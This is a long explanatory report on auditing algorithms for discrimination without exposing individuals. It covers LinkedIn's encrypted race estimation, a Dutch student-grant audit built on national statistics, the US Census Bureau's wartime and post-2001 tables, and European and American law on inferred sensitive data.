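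As in the tax study, weighting people by probability can understate a gap, and the cap may shrink it further. The two tests therefore provide some evidence against large disparities, but they do not show that LinkedIn's systems treat every group equally.

### Whether LinkedIn assigns anyone a race

PPRE calculates six probabilities for each person in a test, and these are individual-level inferences. Anyone who had them could turn them into labels, as the Ally case showed. LinkedIn says that PPRE assigns nobody a race, which is correct in the sense that the system never picks a single category for a member or saves an estimate for later use.

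Encryption protects the probabilities for only part of the process. The testing team's program holds the IDs and probabilities together in readable form before step 1, and it decrypts the probabilities in step 5, after deleting the IDs. In 2024 Badrinarayanan and colleagues hoped to keep the probabilities encrypted even during the final calculation, but the 2026 system still decrypts them.

Osoba and colleagues say that neither team can link a row back to a member once the IDs are removed. This claim may be too strong, because a surname and ZIP code often produce a distinctive set of six probabilities. A tester who recalculated BISG for LinkedIn's members could probably match some of the uncapped rows to them. The test results would still be encrypted, so the tester would learn only that those members were in the product team's data.

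The design still offers useful protection. The product team never sees an individual's race probabilities, so it cannot use them to treat members differently, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues say that LinkedIn does not use them that way. The files that the teams exchange are encrypted, so someone who stole them could not read them. Each team destroys its keys after a test, so someone who broke in later could not decrypt old files.

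PPRE does not prevent LinkedIn as a whole from profiling its members, because the company could run BISG on their names and locations without it. PPRE therefore adds little to what LinkedIn could already do. By contrast, Airbnb's partner creates new judgements about people, and Meta keeps a model that learns about race from behaviour.

The remaining protection comes from the company's own rules. LinkedIn requires approval for each new measurement, sets a minimum number of records and bans some measurements. It also forbids repeating a test with only a few people changed, because that would make differencing possible. Badrinarayanan and colleagues add that members can opt out. But the company can change these rules, and neither Badrinarayanan and colleagues nor Osoba and colleagues disclose the minimum number of records. The two teams that hold the data both work for LinkedIn, so its managers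 could order them to share it. The settlement with Meta provided for an outside reviewer and a court, while LinkedIn consulted outside experts on PPRE's design but approves the measurements itself.

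## Official group counts in a Dutch fairness audit and in wartime America

The companies in the previous section had to estimate people's race before they could count each group. National statistics offices often hold records of people's race or birthplace, so they can count a group without a proxy model. Tables of such counts, which contained no names, exposed discrimination in Dutch checks on student grants in 2024 and helped the US Army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942.

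### How the Dutch agency chose students to check

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gave a grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple formula to help decide whose address to check. Each student got a risk score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. DUO employees then worked through the list for each region and chose whom to investigate.

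According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, journalists reported in 2023 that lawyers were defending 376 students against accusations of misuse, and that 367 of them had a migration background. But these clients were not a random sample of the students checked. The consultancy PwC then compared DUO's checks with migration statistics for postcodes and concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the evidence was still based on surnames and estimates.

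Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could do better because it had data on where students and their parents were born. DUO sent it records for more than 300,000 students, including their risk categories, whether DUO selected them for checks and what those checks found. The office placed each student in one of five categories, such as "born outside Europe" or "born in the Netherlands to a parent born outside Europe". It then counted the students in each category within 1,401 sets, such as everyone labelled high risk in 2014.

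DUO and its auditors at Algorithm Audit received only these totals. The office rounded them to the nearest 10 and withheld results for groups of fewer than 10 people. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the auditors had no data on any individual's migration background.

### What the counts showed

The table uses the 2014 totals from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The last two columns follow from the first two by the same arithmetic used in quantification to turn group shares into approval rates.

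| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background | Rate for that group | Rate for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | – | – |
| Labelled high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 28% | 14% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 0.09% |

Algorithm Audit compares students with a non-European background only with students of Dutch origin, leaving out the 6.3% with a background elsewhere in Europe. Students in the first group were 2.0 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk, 6.2 times as likely to get a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. (The addendum also gives 40.5% for the share in the fourth row, but only 45.5% fits its totals.) These figures cover every student who had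 the grant on 1 February 2014, so they contain no sampling error.

Education level and distance from parents explain the formula's bias. On the lowest vocational courses, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was about 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age reduced the bias, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the formula gave younger students higher scores.

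The formula accounted for only part of the disparity. Among students labelled high risk, DUO's employees were 5.5 times as likely to select someone with a non-European background as someone of Dutch origin. An audit of the formula alone would have missed most of this difference. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and did not investigate the cause. The agency's working instructions, which excluded student houses from home visits, may be one cause. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC also found that employees' choices led to more checks in areas with many immigrants.

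In 2019, when the grant went mainly to vocational students, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk. This nearly equal rate hid a disparity because it combined migrants with the Dutch-born children of migrants. The Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories. But the formula put students in an "unknown" category if it lacked their parents' address, and many of those students had been born outside Europe. The audit could not examine grandchildren of migrants, because Statistics Netherlands counts them as Dutch.

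Rounding had little effect on the main results but made small groups hard to assess. In 2019 DUO selected about 40 students with an unknown risk, of whom about 30 had a non-European background. The unrounded share could have been anywhere from 25 out of 44 (57%) to 34 out of 35 (97%).

### What the totals could not settle

The 2014 totals also imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of misuse, compared with 16% of visits to other students. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. More checks would produce more findings, but would not by themselves raise the share of checks that find misuse.

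Misuse may have been more common among the students DUO selected from that group, or inspectors may have been quicker to conclude that those students were cheating. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. DUO had visited some students at random in 2014 and 2017, but Algorithm Audit considered those samples too small to compare misuse across groups. Algorithm Audit also could not examine how inspectors conducted their visits.

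Larger random samples would have helped. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, a Dutch state commission has since advised the government to abandon data-driven profiling and check people either at random or universally. Random checks would avoid the formula's bias and show how common misuse is in each group.

The government acted before it had an answer. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had already halted the formula, and in March 2024 he and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. Holstege and colleagues report that the government announced a €61 million compensation plan that year. In November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

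Group totals could not show which students to compensate, but DUO already knew whom it had penalised, so it could pay all of them without knowing anyone's background. The agencies in the Ally case could not do this because they had limited payments to minority borrowers.

### What this method requires

An audit like this needs an outside body with reliable records of the attribute, a way to match them to the organisation's own files, and legal authority to match them. Few companies have access to all three. El-Badry and Swanson (2007) point out in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States* that the country has no continuous population register. The Federal Reserve's 2007 study of credit scores required an instruction from Congress.

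The method also works only for attributes that the state records. It still requires individual-level data, since Statistics Netherlands had to attach a category to each student before it could count them. The method protects students by keeping those records from DUO, which could have used them to treat students differently.

Holstege and colleagues tested an alternative for auditors without such a partner. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find groups with unusually high or low rates of high-risk labels. Using only education, age and distance, it found three clusters of students in the 2014 data. The formula had labelled 50% of one cluster high risk, 19% of another and 3% of the third.

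That result is expected, because those three characteristics determined the risk score. The link to migration came from the official counts. Holstege and colleagues took the non-European share for each combination of education, age and distance, and averaged these shares across each cluster. They estimated that 41% of the high-risk cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the other two. Without the counts, the software would have shown only that the formula singled out vocational students living near their parents, which DUO already knew.

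Like the census tables behind BISG, these counts could supply the probabilities for a proxy model. In 2014, 65.8% of students aged 23 or 24 on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 11.3% of university students aged 19 or 20. A surname would often be a stronger clue to a student's background, so the counts probably add little to what a profiler could infer without them.

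### How census tables aided the 1942 removals

Dutch history shows how dangerous the underlying records can be. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) describes a population register that Dutch officials built before the Second World War to follow each person through life. By early 1941, under German occupation, the head of the registration office had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Other differences between the countries may explain part of that gap, but Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, who had mostly avoided registration, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register and the census.

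That register listed named people, but the US Census Bureau helped officials remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast by supplying totals. The bureau had recorded race in the 1940 census, and it published its first table on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In January 1942 it gave the military totals for census tracts, which are small parts of a city or county. It later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help. The government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*.

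Seltzer and Anderson call such tables "mesodata", meaning totals for areas small enough to guide field operations. They distinguish mesodata from macrodata, which cover places such as states and large cities, and from microdata, which describe individuals. The removal orders applied to people because of their ancestry, so the army did not need evidence about any individual. It could use block totals to see which streets to clear and roughly how many people to expect. Calisphere, a Californian digital archive, holds a wartime press release that identified the areas with the most residents of Japanese ancestry. According to the archive's description, the aim was to speed up the removals by getting people in those areas to report to service centres early.

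Block totals were less useful for finding people who did not report. At a Senate hearing in March 1942, Senator Warren Austin said that census names and addresses would let the army compare its list of evacuees with the census. In *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer trace the effort to release such records back to 1939, when the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed giving investigators access. The census director at the time opposed the plan, and the government dropped it. His successor, J.C. Capt, began lobbying for a similar change in 1941, and Congress lifted the confidentiality rules in late March 1942.

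The army might well have carried out the removals without the bureau's help. Seltzer and Anderson argue more modestly that withholding data makes an abuse less efficient, which can reduce how many people are harmed or for how long.

### The later discovery that the bureau released names

For decades the Census Bureau defended itself by saying it had not identified anyone. In *How the Census Bureau Sent Japanese-Americans to Concentration Camps*, Bovard (1989) reports a spokesman's argument that the bureau had not breached confidentiality because it gave out no names or exact addresses.

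In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson showed that the Census Bureau had also given out names. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Secret Service asked the bureau in August 1943 for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, DC, while investigating reported threats to President Roosevelt. The bureau supplied information on individuals in the Washington area. The records do not indicate that it was asked for such information, or gave it, anywhere else, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

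The disclosure was legal under the 1942 act, and it came more than a year after the removals began, on the other side of the country. On the evidence found so far, the bureau helped with the West Coast removals only by providing tables, maps and staff.

Even those counts are hard to reconcile with the law in force when the bureau began supplying them. The 1929 census act forbade publications that identified an individual and, as Anderson and Seltzer point out, also banned any use of census information that would harm the people it described. In its defence, the bureau addressed only the rule against identifying individuals.

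Congress removed most of the authority to release individual records in 1976, according to a paper by Anderson. That change did not address small-area tables, which caused another controversy after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Tables of Arab Americans for homeland security officials

The Census Bureau gave US homeland security officials two tables showing how many people had reported Arab ancestry in the 2000 census. The first, in August 2002, listed cities of at least 10,000 people that had 1,000 or more residents of Arab ancestry. The second, in December 2003, ran to more than a thousand pages and gave totals by ZIP code, with separate figures for groups such as Egyptians, Iraqis, Lebanese and Palestinians. The figures came from a questionnaire sent to a sample of the population, so they were estimates rather than full counts.

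The public learned of the tables in July 2004, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained internal emails. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* reproduces a customs official's reply to a census analyst who had asked how the department was using the data. The official said the purpose was to decide which languages to use on airport signs telling travellers to declare currency.

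El-Badry and Swanson doubt this explanation. They ask why the department would need totals by ZIP code, or for cities without airports, and they cite census figures showing that 98% of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. Anderson and Seltzer call the stated purpose "patently absurd". The released documents do not show that anyone used the tables to investigate or detain people, so the case is evidence of a risk rather than of harm like that in 1942.

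The bureau had broken no law. Its director said the customs official could have made the tables on the bureau's public website but had not known how. According to Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security*, the deputy director said the bureau had no authority to decide which organisation gets which information.

After protests from civil rights and ethnic organisations, the bureau announced that it would no longer help law enforcement or intelligence agencies with tables on ethnic groups and other "sensitive" populations. The customs service changed its policy on requesting such data in August 2004, and in March 2005 the bureau announced the appointment of a privacy officer. These rules limited special assistance to security agencies, but an official who understood the website could still make the same tables.

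El-Badry and Swanson expect such episodes to reduce trust in the census and lead fewer people to answer it. That is plausible, but they had no measurements from before and after the disclosure. If they are right, the groups would bear part of the harm, because undercounted groups are harder to include in a fairness audit.

### How a count can harm a group without naming anyone

Privacy law usually protects individuals from being identified. Scholars including Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot have argued that groups need protection too, an idea known as group privacy. Rainer Mühlhoff has made a related argument that predictions can expose one person by using data about others. The 1942 tables are a clear example of harm to a group. A family on a mapped block lost its home because of its ancestry, and it made little difference whether the map included the family's name.

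Counts for small areas make this kind of targeting much easier. Suppose 500 members of a minority live in a city of 100,000 people. Someone who knows only the city's total and searches at random will find about one member for every 200 people checked. If a table shows that 400 of them live on 20 blocks of 100 people each, one person in five on those blocks is a member, and searching there is 40 times as efficient.

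Minimum group sizes and random noise do little to prevent this, because they are designed to protect individuals. With ε = 1, differential privacy would typically change a block's total of 20 by only one or two people, so the block would still stand out. A small-area table can also identify people directly. If a block has 30 residents and the table shows 30 members, every resident is a member.

Coarse counts carry much less of this risk. Seltzer and Anderson accept that totals for countries, states and large cities are usually of limited use for carrying out an abuse. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Report on Arab Population Released by Census Bureau* (2003) describes national, regional and state figures that the bureau published on 3 December 2003, the same month it sent the ZIP code table. The national count of about 1.2 million people reporting Arab ancestry cannot be used to find the streets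 where they live.

How coarse a count must be to be safe depends on how the group is spread out. Seltzer and Anderson note that the total for a single small village may be enough to guide an operation, while a large city's total would need breaking down further. The Dutch tables were of little use for this because they divided students by education, age and distance to their parents rather than by where they lived.

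Coarse counts can still damage a group's reputation. A politician could quote the finding that 86.3% of students caught misusing the grant had a non-European background without mentioning that DUO had visited that group about six times as often. Aggregate data can also help a government manage an abuse at the policy level. According to Seltzer and Anderson, Stalin's government used the 1937 Soviet census mainly to evaluate its policies, including those related to forced migration.

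A stated purpose is a weak safeguard unless someone checks that the data fit it. The Dutch auditors asked for totals at each stage of DUO's selection process to find out whether DUO treated groups differently. The customs official wanted to choose languages for airport signs but received ancestry figures for ZIP codes across the country. Figures on the languages that passengers spoke at each airport would have suited that purpose better and been much less useful for finding Arab neighbourhoods.

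Not recording the attribute is the surest protection, but it would have made the Dutch audit impossible. Seltzer and Anderson observe that advocates for some vulnerable groups in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of detailed census questions, because the answers help justify programmes that redress past discrimination.

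## How laws treat inferred attributes

The systems that Airbnb, Meta and LinkedIn built estimate race only for people in the United States. In the European Union, similar estimates would come under the GDPR, which bans organisations from processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. Article 9 lists this data as data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or age.

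An organisation can guess someone's ethnicity without asking them. Lawmakers, courts and regulators have therefore had to decide whether such a guess counts as sensitive data and whether an auditor may make one.

| Rule | Is an inferred attribute sensitive data? | May a fairness audit use one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, if the attribute is on the Article 9 list | Only under an exception, such as explicit consent |
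| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Same as above | Yes, if strictly necessary and under six conditions |
| UK data protection law | The regulator treats guessed ethnicity as sensitive | The regulator considers guesses from names too inaccurate |
| New York City's hiring law | Not addressed | No |
| Colorado's draft insurance rule | Not addressed | Insurers would have to use one |

### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

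In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing the name of a person's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their private interests, including information about a spouse, cohabitee or partner. The authorities published these declarations online, and a person they had sanctioned for not filing one went to court. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the ruling covers any personal data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly.

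The Court could have read the law more narrowly, because Article 9 protects data "revealing" ethnic origin but only data "concerning" sexual orientation. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that names such as Max, Alex or Pat do not in themselves concern anyone's orientation.

In October 2024 the Court went further in *Lindenapotheke*, a case about people who bought medicines online without a prescription. It held that an order can count as health data whether or not the information is accurate and whether or not the seller wants to obtain sensitive data, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*. The Court rejected the advice of its Advocate General, who had argued that an order is not health data if it supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions, since the buyer may not be the patient.

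On that reasoning, a company could not avoid Article 9 by showing that its proxy model is often wrong, and the people the model mislabels would have the same protection as those it labels correctly. Intent does not matter either, so a shop can hold sensitive data without trying to infer anything. PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR* reports that a court in Wiesbaden criticised a data protection authority for ruling out Article 9 protection for a customer's shopping-cart data.

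### A limit on what counts as revealing

Four Austrian athletes objected to anti-doping bodies publishing their names, violations and bans online, arguing that these were health data. In *Case C-474/24* (July 2026), the CJEU repeated that data count as health data if they can reveal something about a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". But it found that a ban for breaking anti-doping rules does not, in principle, reveal anything about health, and that even the name of the banned substance is generally not enough to do so.

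The name could be enough when combined with other information, for example if an athlete had taken a drug for a particular illness without applying for a medical exemption. The Court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether the published details were enough. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes that the same information can be neutral in one setting and sensitive in another.

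Under the ruling, companies can argue that a surname or postcode in a customer file is not sensitive by itself. That argument is much weaker once an auditor runs the file through a formula like BISG, because the calculation is a deduction about ethnic origin. Very weak estimates are harder to classify. If a model gives every applicant a 30% probability of belonging to a minority, the estimate adds no information about any applicant beyond the group's overall share. None of these rulings sets a minimum probability.

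### The AI Act's ban on biometric sorting

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that categorise people individually from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it does not apply to BISG or the Likes model, which use names, postcodes and Facebook Likes. Sex is missing from this list too, so the ban would not stop the gender-guessing billboard that Keyes describes. It also would not cover Airbnb's method, in which people rather than software judge race from photos, although European data protection law would still apply.

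An exception allows developers to label lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which lets them check whether a collection of face images includes enough people of each ethnic group. The word "individually" in the rule also affects how it applies to group-level estimates. Software that labels every face in a crowd and reports only the totals still appears to categorise people individually, even if it deletes the labels at once. There is a stronger argument that the rule does not cover software that estimates the totals without classifying any face.

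### Permission to look for bias

The AI Act also permits some uses of sensitive data to find discrimination. It originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, the developers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The stated reason is that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, or from tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that score applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

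The EU made more organisations eligible but kept the test strict. When the European Commission proposed the change, EU data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final political agreement restored that standard. An organisation must meet six conditions:

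- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
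- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a's ban on access by other parties would make some of the safeguards in earlier cases hard to use. Airbnb protects guests partly by having an outside company, rather than its own staff, assign race. Article 4a appears to rule this out, unless a contractor acting on the company's instructions does not count as another party. An independent auditor who needed to see individual records would face the same problem.

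The first condition favours anonymised totals where they exist, though most companies have no source for them. Statistics Netherlands gave DUO's auditors rounded counts, so an agency in DUO's position would struggle to show that it needed to hold data on students' backgrounds itself.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law, including the GDPR, still applies alongside Article 4a, so an auditor also needs an ordinary legal basis and must use no more data than necessary. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

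Most of the organisations that gained the permission can choose not to use it. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and reduce bias, but the 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules, though it lets providers start preparing now. For everyone else, Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. A company whose lawyers fear the possible results of an audit can therefore still decline to run one.

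Ceccon and colleagues found that policy also leaves the details of bias detection almost entirely undefined. They propose measuring how strongly a dataset encodes a sensitive attribute by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the other columns and using its AUC as the score. An audit that uses this method can therefore create the kind of inference tool it is meant to guard against. Their experiments suggest that the encoding is worth measuring, because proxies combined with biased outcome records caused far more discrimination than a shortage of training data about a group.

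### Whether a quantifier needs the permission

An auditor who uses quantification needs Article 4a only if the hidden attribute is on the Article 9 list. In two of the three datasets that Fabris and colleagues tested, the hidden attribute was sex, which is not on the list, so an auditor estimating women's share of approved applicants needs only an ordinary legal basis. In the third dataset, it was race, which is on the list.

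For race, the auxiliary set is sensitive data on any reading of the law, since it records what people said about themselves. The auditor could ask those people for explicit consent, another exception to the ban. But they cannot consent for the applicants in the audit, whom most quantifiers score one by one. The GDPR's definition of processing includes using and combining data, so it covers the scoring even if the auditor deletes each score after adding it to a total. Only the final estimate falls outside the law, because a minority's share of thousands of applicants does not relate to any identifiable person.

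An auditor could try to avoid needing the permission by using weak proxies. With the weak classifier in the earlier example, being flagged raises someone's probability of membership only from 20% to 23%, and the auditor could cite the doping case to argue that this reveals nothing. That argument gets weaker as the classifier improves, so the audits with the most precise results most clearly need permission.

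The case for exemption is strongest for a method that never scores individuals, such as one that uses only the number of applicants in each district. But the applicants' addresses are still personal data, and a strict court might find that they can reveal ethnicity.

Quantification may be more useful for meeting the conditions of Article 4a than for avoiding them. If the attributes of 1,000 volunteers are enough to audit a million customers, a company will find it hard to argue that it must record every customer's ethnicity. The deletion rule is harder to meet, because the auditor needs the auxiliary set again whenever the decision model changes. The data must be deleted "once the bias has been corrected", but a company that updates its model every month may never finish auditing it.

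### The UK regulator's objection to guessing from names

In November 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published findings from audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications instead of asking, and the companies used these inferences to check for bias. The ICO concluded that the inferred data were not accurate enough for that purpose. It also found that companies often had no lawful basis for the inferences and that candidates did not know about them.

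Under the CJEU's approach, an inaccurate inference can still be sensitive data, so a company cannot avoid the rules by pointing to its errors. The ICO treats inaccuracy as a reason to bar a company from using the inference at all. A company whose model guesses ethnicity badly could therefore be subject to the strictest rules and also in breach of them.

The ICO is right that a name is a poor guide to one person's ethnicity, but an audit needs accurate rates for groups. The US tax researchers showed a large disparity even though their estimates were often wrong about individuals, but they had millions of returns and could use voter records to check the direction of their errors. A recruitment company with a few thousand candidates and no such check would have much less reason to trust its figures.

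UK law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. They may not use that permission to make decisions about particular people. This restriction matches the distinction between counting a group and labelling its members, but it applies to the purpose of the processing. An organisation can therefore hold records on individuals as long as it does not use them to make decisions about those individuals.

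### New York City and Colorado

American rules differ on whether a bias audit should use inferred data. New York City does not allow auditors to infer anyone's race or sex for audits under Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and the employer must publish the resulting "impact ratios". If an employer lacks enough data, the auditor may use test data. The published summary must state how many people the audit left out because their group was unknown.

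Colorado took the opposite approach with insurers. A 2021 state law forbids them from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, but does not require them to ask customers their race. In September 2023 the state insurance regulator published a draft rule under which life insurers would estimate race with BIFSG, a version of BISG that adds first names. They would then compare approval rates and premiums by estimated race, and look more closely at their data if approval rates differed by at least 5 percentage points.

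One practical reason for the difference is that many American employers already invite applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form, so a ban on guesses still leaves auditors with some data. Life insurers generally have no such records, so if Colorado also banned estimates, its insurers would have almost nothing to test.

New York's rule also prevents auditors from choosing whichever proxy gives the most flattering result. A published ratio based on self-reported data is easier to check, and nobody has to guess an applicant's identity. But the applicants who report their race may be unrepresentative. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 500 white applicants (20%) and 50 of 500 Black applicants (10%), a ratio of 0.5. If 400 white applicants report their race and the tool selected 80 of them, their rate is still 20%. If only 200 Black applicants do so and the tool selected 32 of them,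 their rate appears to be 16%. The published ratio would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, making the gap look much smaller than it is.

Estimates would cover everyone in that example. If a proxy gave each applicant an 80% probability of belonging to their true group, weighting by probability would produce selection rates of 18% and 12%, a ratio of 0.67, which is still too favourable but closer to the truth. With more representative volunteers, self-reported data would do better.

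With estimates of the same quality and two groups of equal size, weighting would shrink a real gap of 7 percentage points in approval rates to 4.2, which is below Colorado's threshold. An insurer could then avoid further testing because its proxy was weak, so it would have little reason to improve the estimates. Labelling each person with their most likely race could instead exaggerate the gap, for the reasons Chen and colleagues found. A fixed threshold means little unless the regulator also specifies how insurers should use the probabilities and report their errors.

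Neither system does much to prevent later misuse of the individual data behind a group-level result. Colorado's general privacy law comes closer. IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* reports that companies generally have to delete "sensitive data inferences" within hours under that law. An example is deducing someone's religion from location data that show a visit to a mosque. An auditor could meet such a limit by keeping only totals. The company could still recalculate the probabilities, though in US credit there is less reason to calculate them for an audit since the 2026 rule change.

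### Solove's case against a category of sensitive data

All these rules have to separate sensitive data from ordinary data. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in October 2026 that AI has made this nearly impossible. One of his examples is a 2012 report that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. Customers who let the shop record those purchases had not knowingly disclosed a pregnancy. Solove argues that such inferences also undermine consent, because a company can list the data it collects in a privacy notice but not everything it may later infer from them.

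In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes including religion, health and sexual orientation. If a law protects only the attributes that people state, companies can get around it by inferring them. Solove argues that if it also protects any data that could support an inference, the sensitive categories "can swallow up everything" and most organisations are already breaking the law. What counts as sensitive would also change as AI improves. The same shopping list could go from ordinary data to health data because someone had trained a better model.

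Solove proposes instead that laws regulate how organisations use data, according to the harm and risk of each use. Under such a law, adding up race probabilities to check a lender's approval rates would need lighter rules than using the same probabilities to decide whom to offer a loan. The approach could also cover harmful uses of data that no list includes.

The argument works better as a literal description of the CJEU's test than as a claim about what anyone can reliably learn. One of Solove's examples is a study that inferred drug use from Facebook Likes with 65% accuracy, which would be a poor basis for a claim about a named person. In the doping case, the Court declined to treat every conceivable deduction as enough to make data sensitive. Courts may be able to limit the category by asking how much the data reveal in context, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance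 which data are covered.

### Keeping the category

The main legal reason for a broad category, given by the CJEU, is that protection would lose its effectiveness if organisations could freely process data that revealed sensitive information only indirectly. The American legal scholar Paul Ohm tried to give the category a firmer basis instead of abandoning it. According to an abstract that Dissent (2014) posted on a privacy blog, Ohm thought lawmakers had barely explained why some information deserves special protection, and he surveyed dozens of laws to develop a multi-factor test. His work came before Solove's criticism, so it does not answer the point that almost any data can now support an inference. American lawmakers have nevertheless continued to adopt the category, and Solove, who calls it unworkable in TeachPrivacy's *Personal and Sensitive Data*, acknowledges there that all the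 new US state consumer privacy laws recognise sensitive data.

Regulators can also enforce a rule based on sensitive categories before anyone is harmed, which is harder with a rule based on harm. By the time investigators can prove that a list of pregnant women caused harm, the broker may have sold it many times. The 1929 US census act banned harmful uses of census information, which is close to what Solove recommends, yet the Census Bureau still supplied the tables used in the 1942 removals. That failure shows that someone outside the organisation has to enforce a harm rule, though it doesn't show that a modern one would fail.

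Banning inference itself would go too far. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of work by Alicia Solow-Niederman, Ohm notes that inference can advance science as well as cause harm, and that it is hard to prevent one while permitting the other. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* proposes regulating the ability to infer, partly through mandatory impact assessments, because people cannot inspect or delete an inference that a model has not yet made. Such a rule could cover a company's proxy model even when the company stores no labels. But an auditor and an advertiser can use the same model, so the regulator would still have to examine how each uses it.
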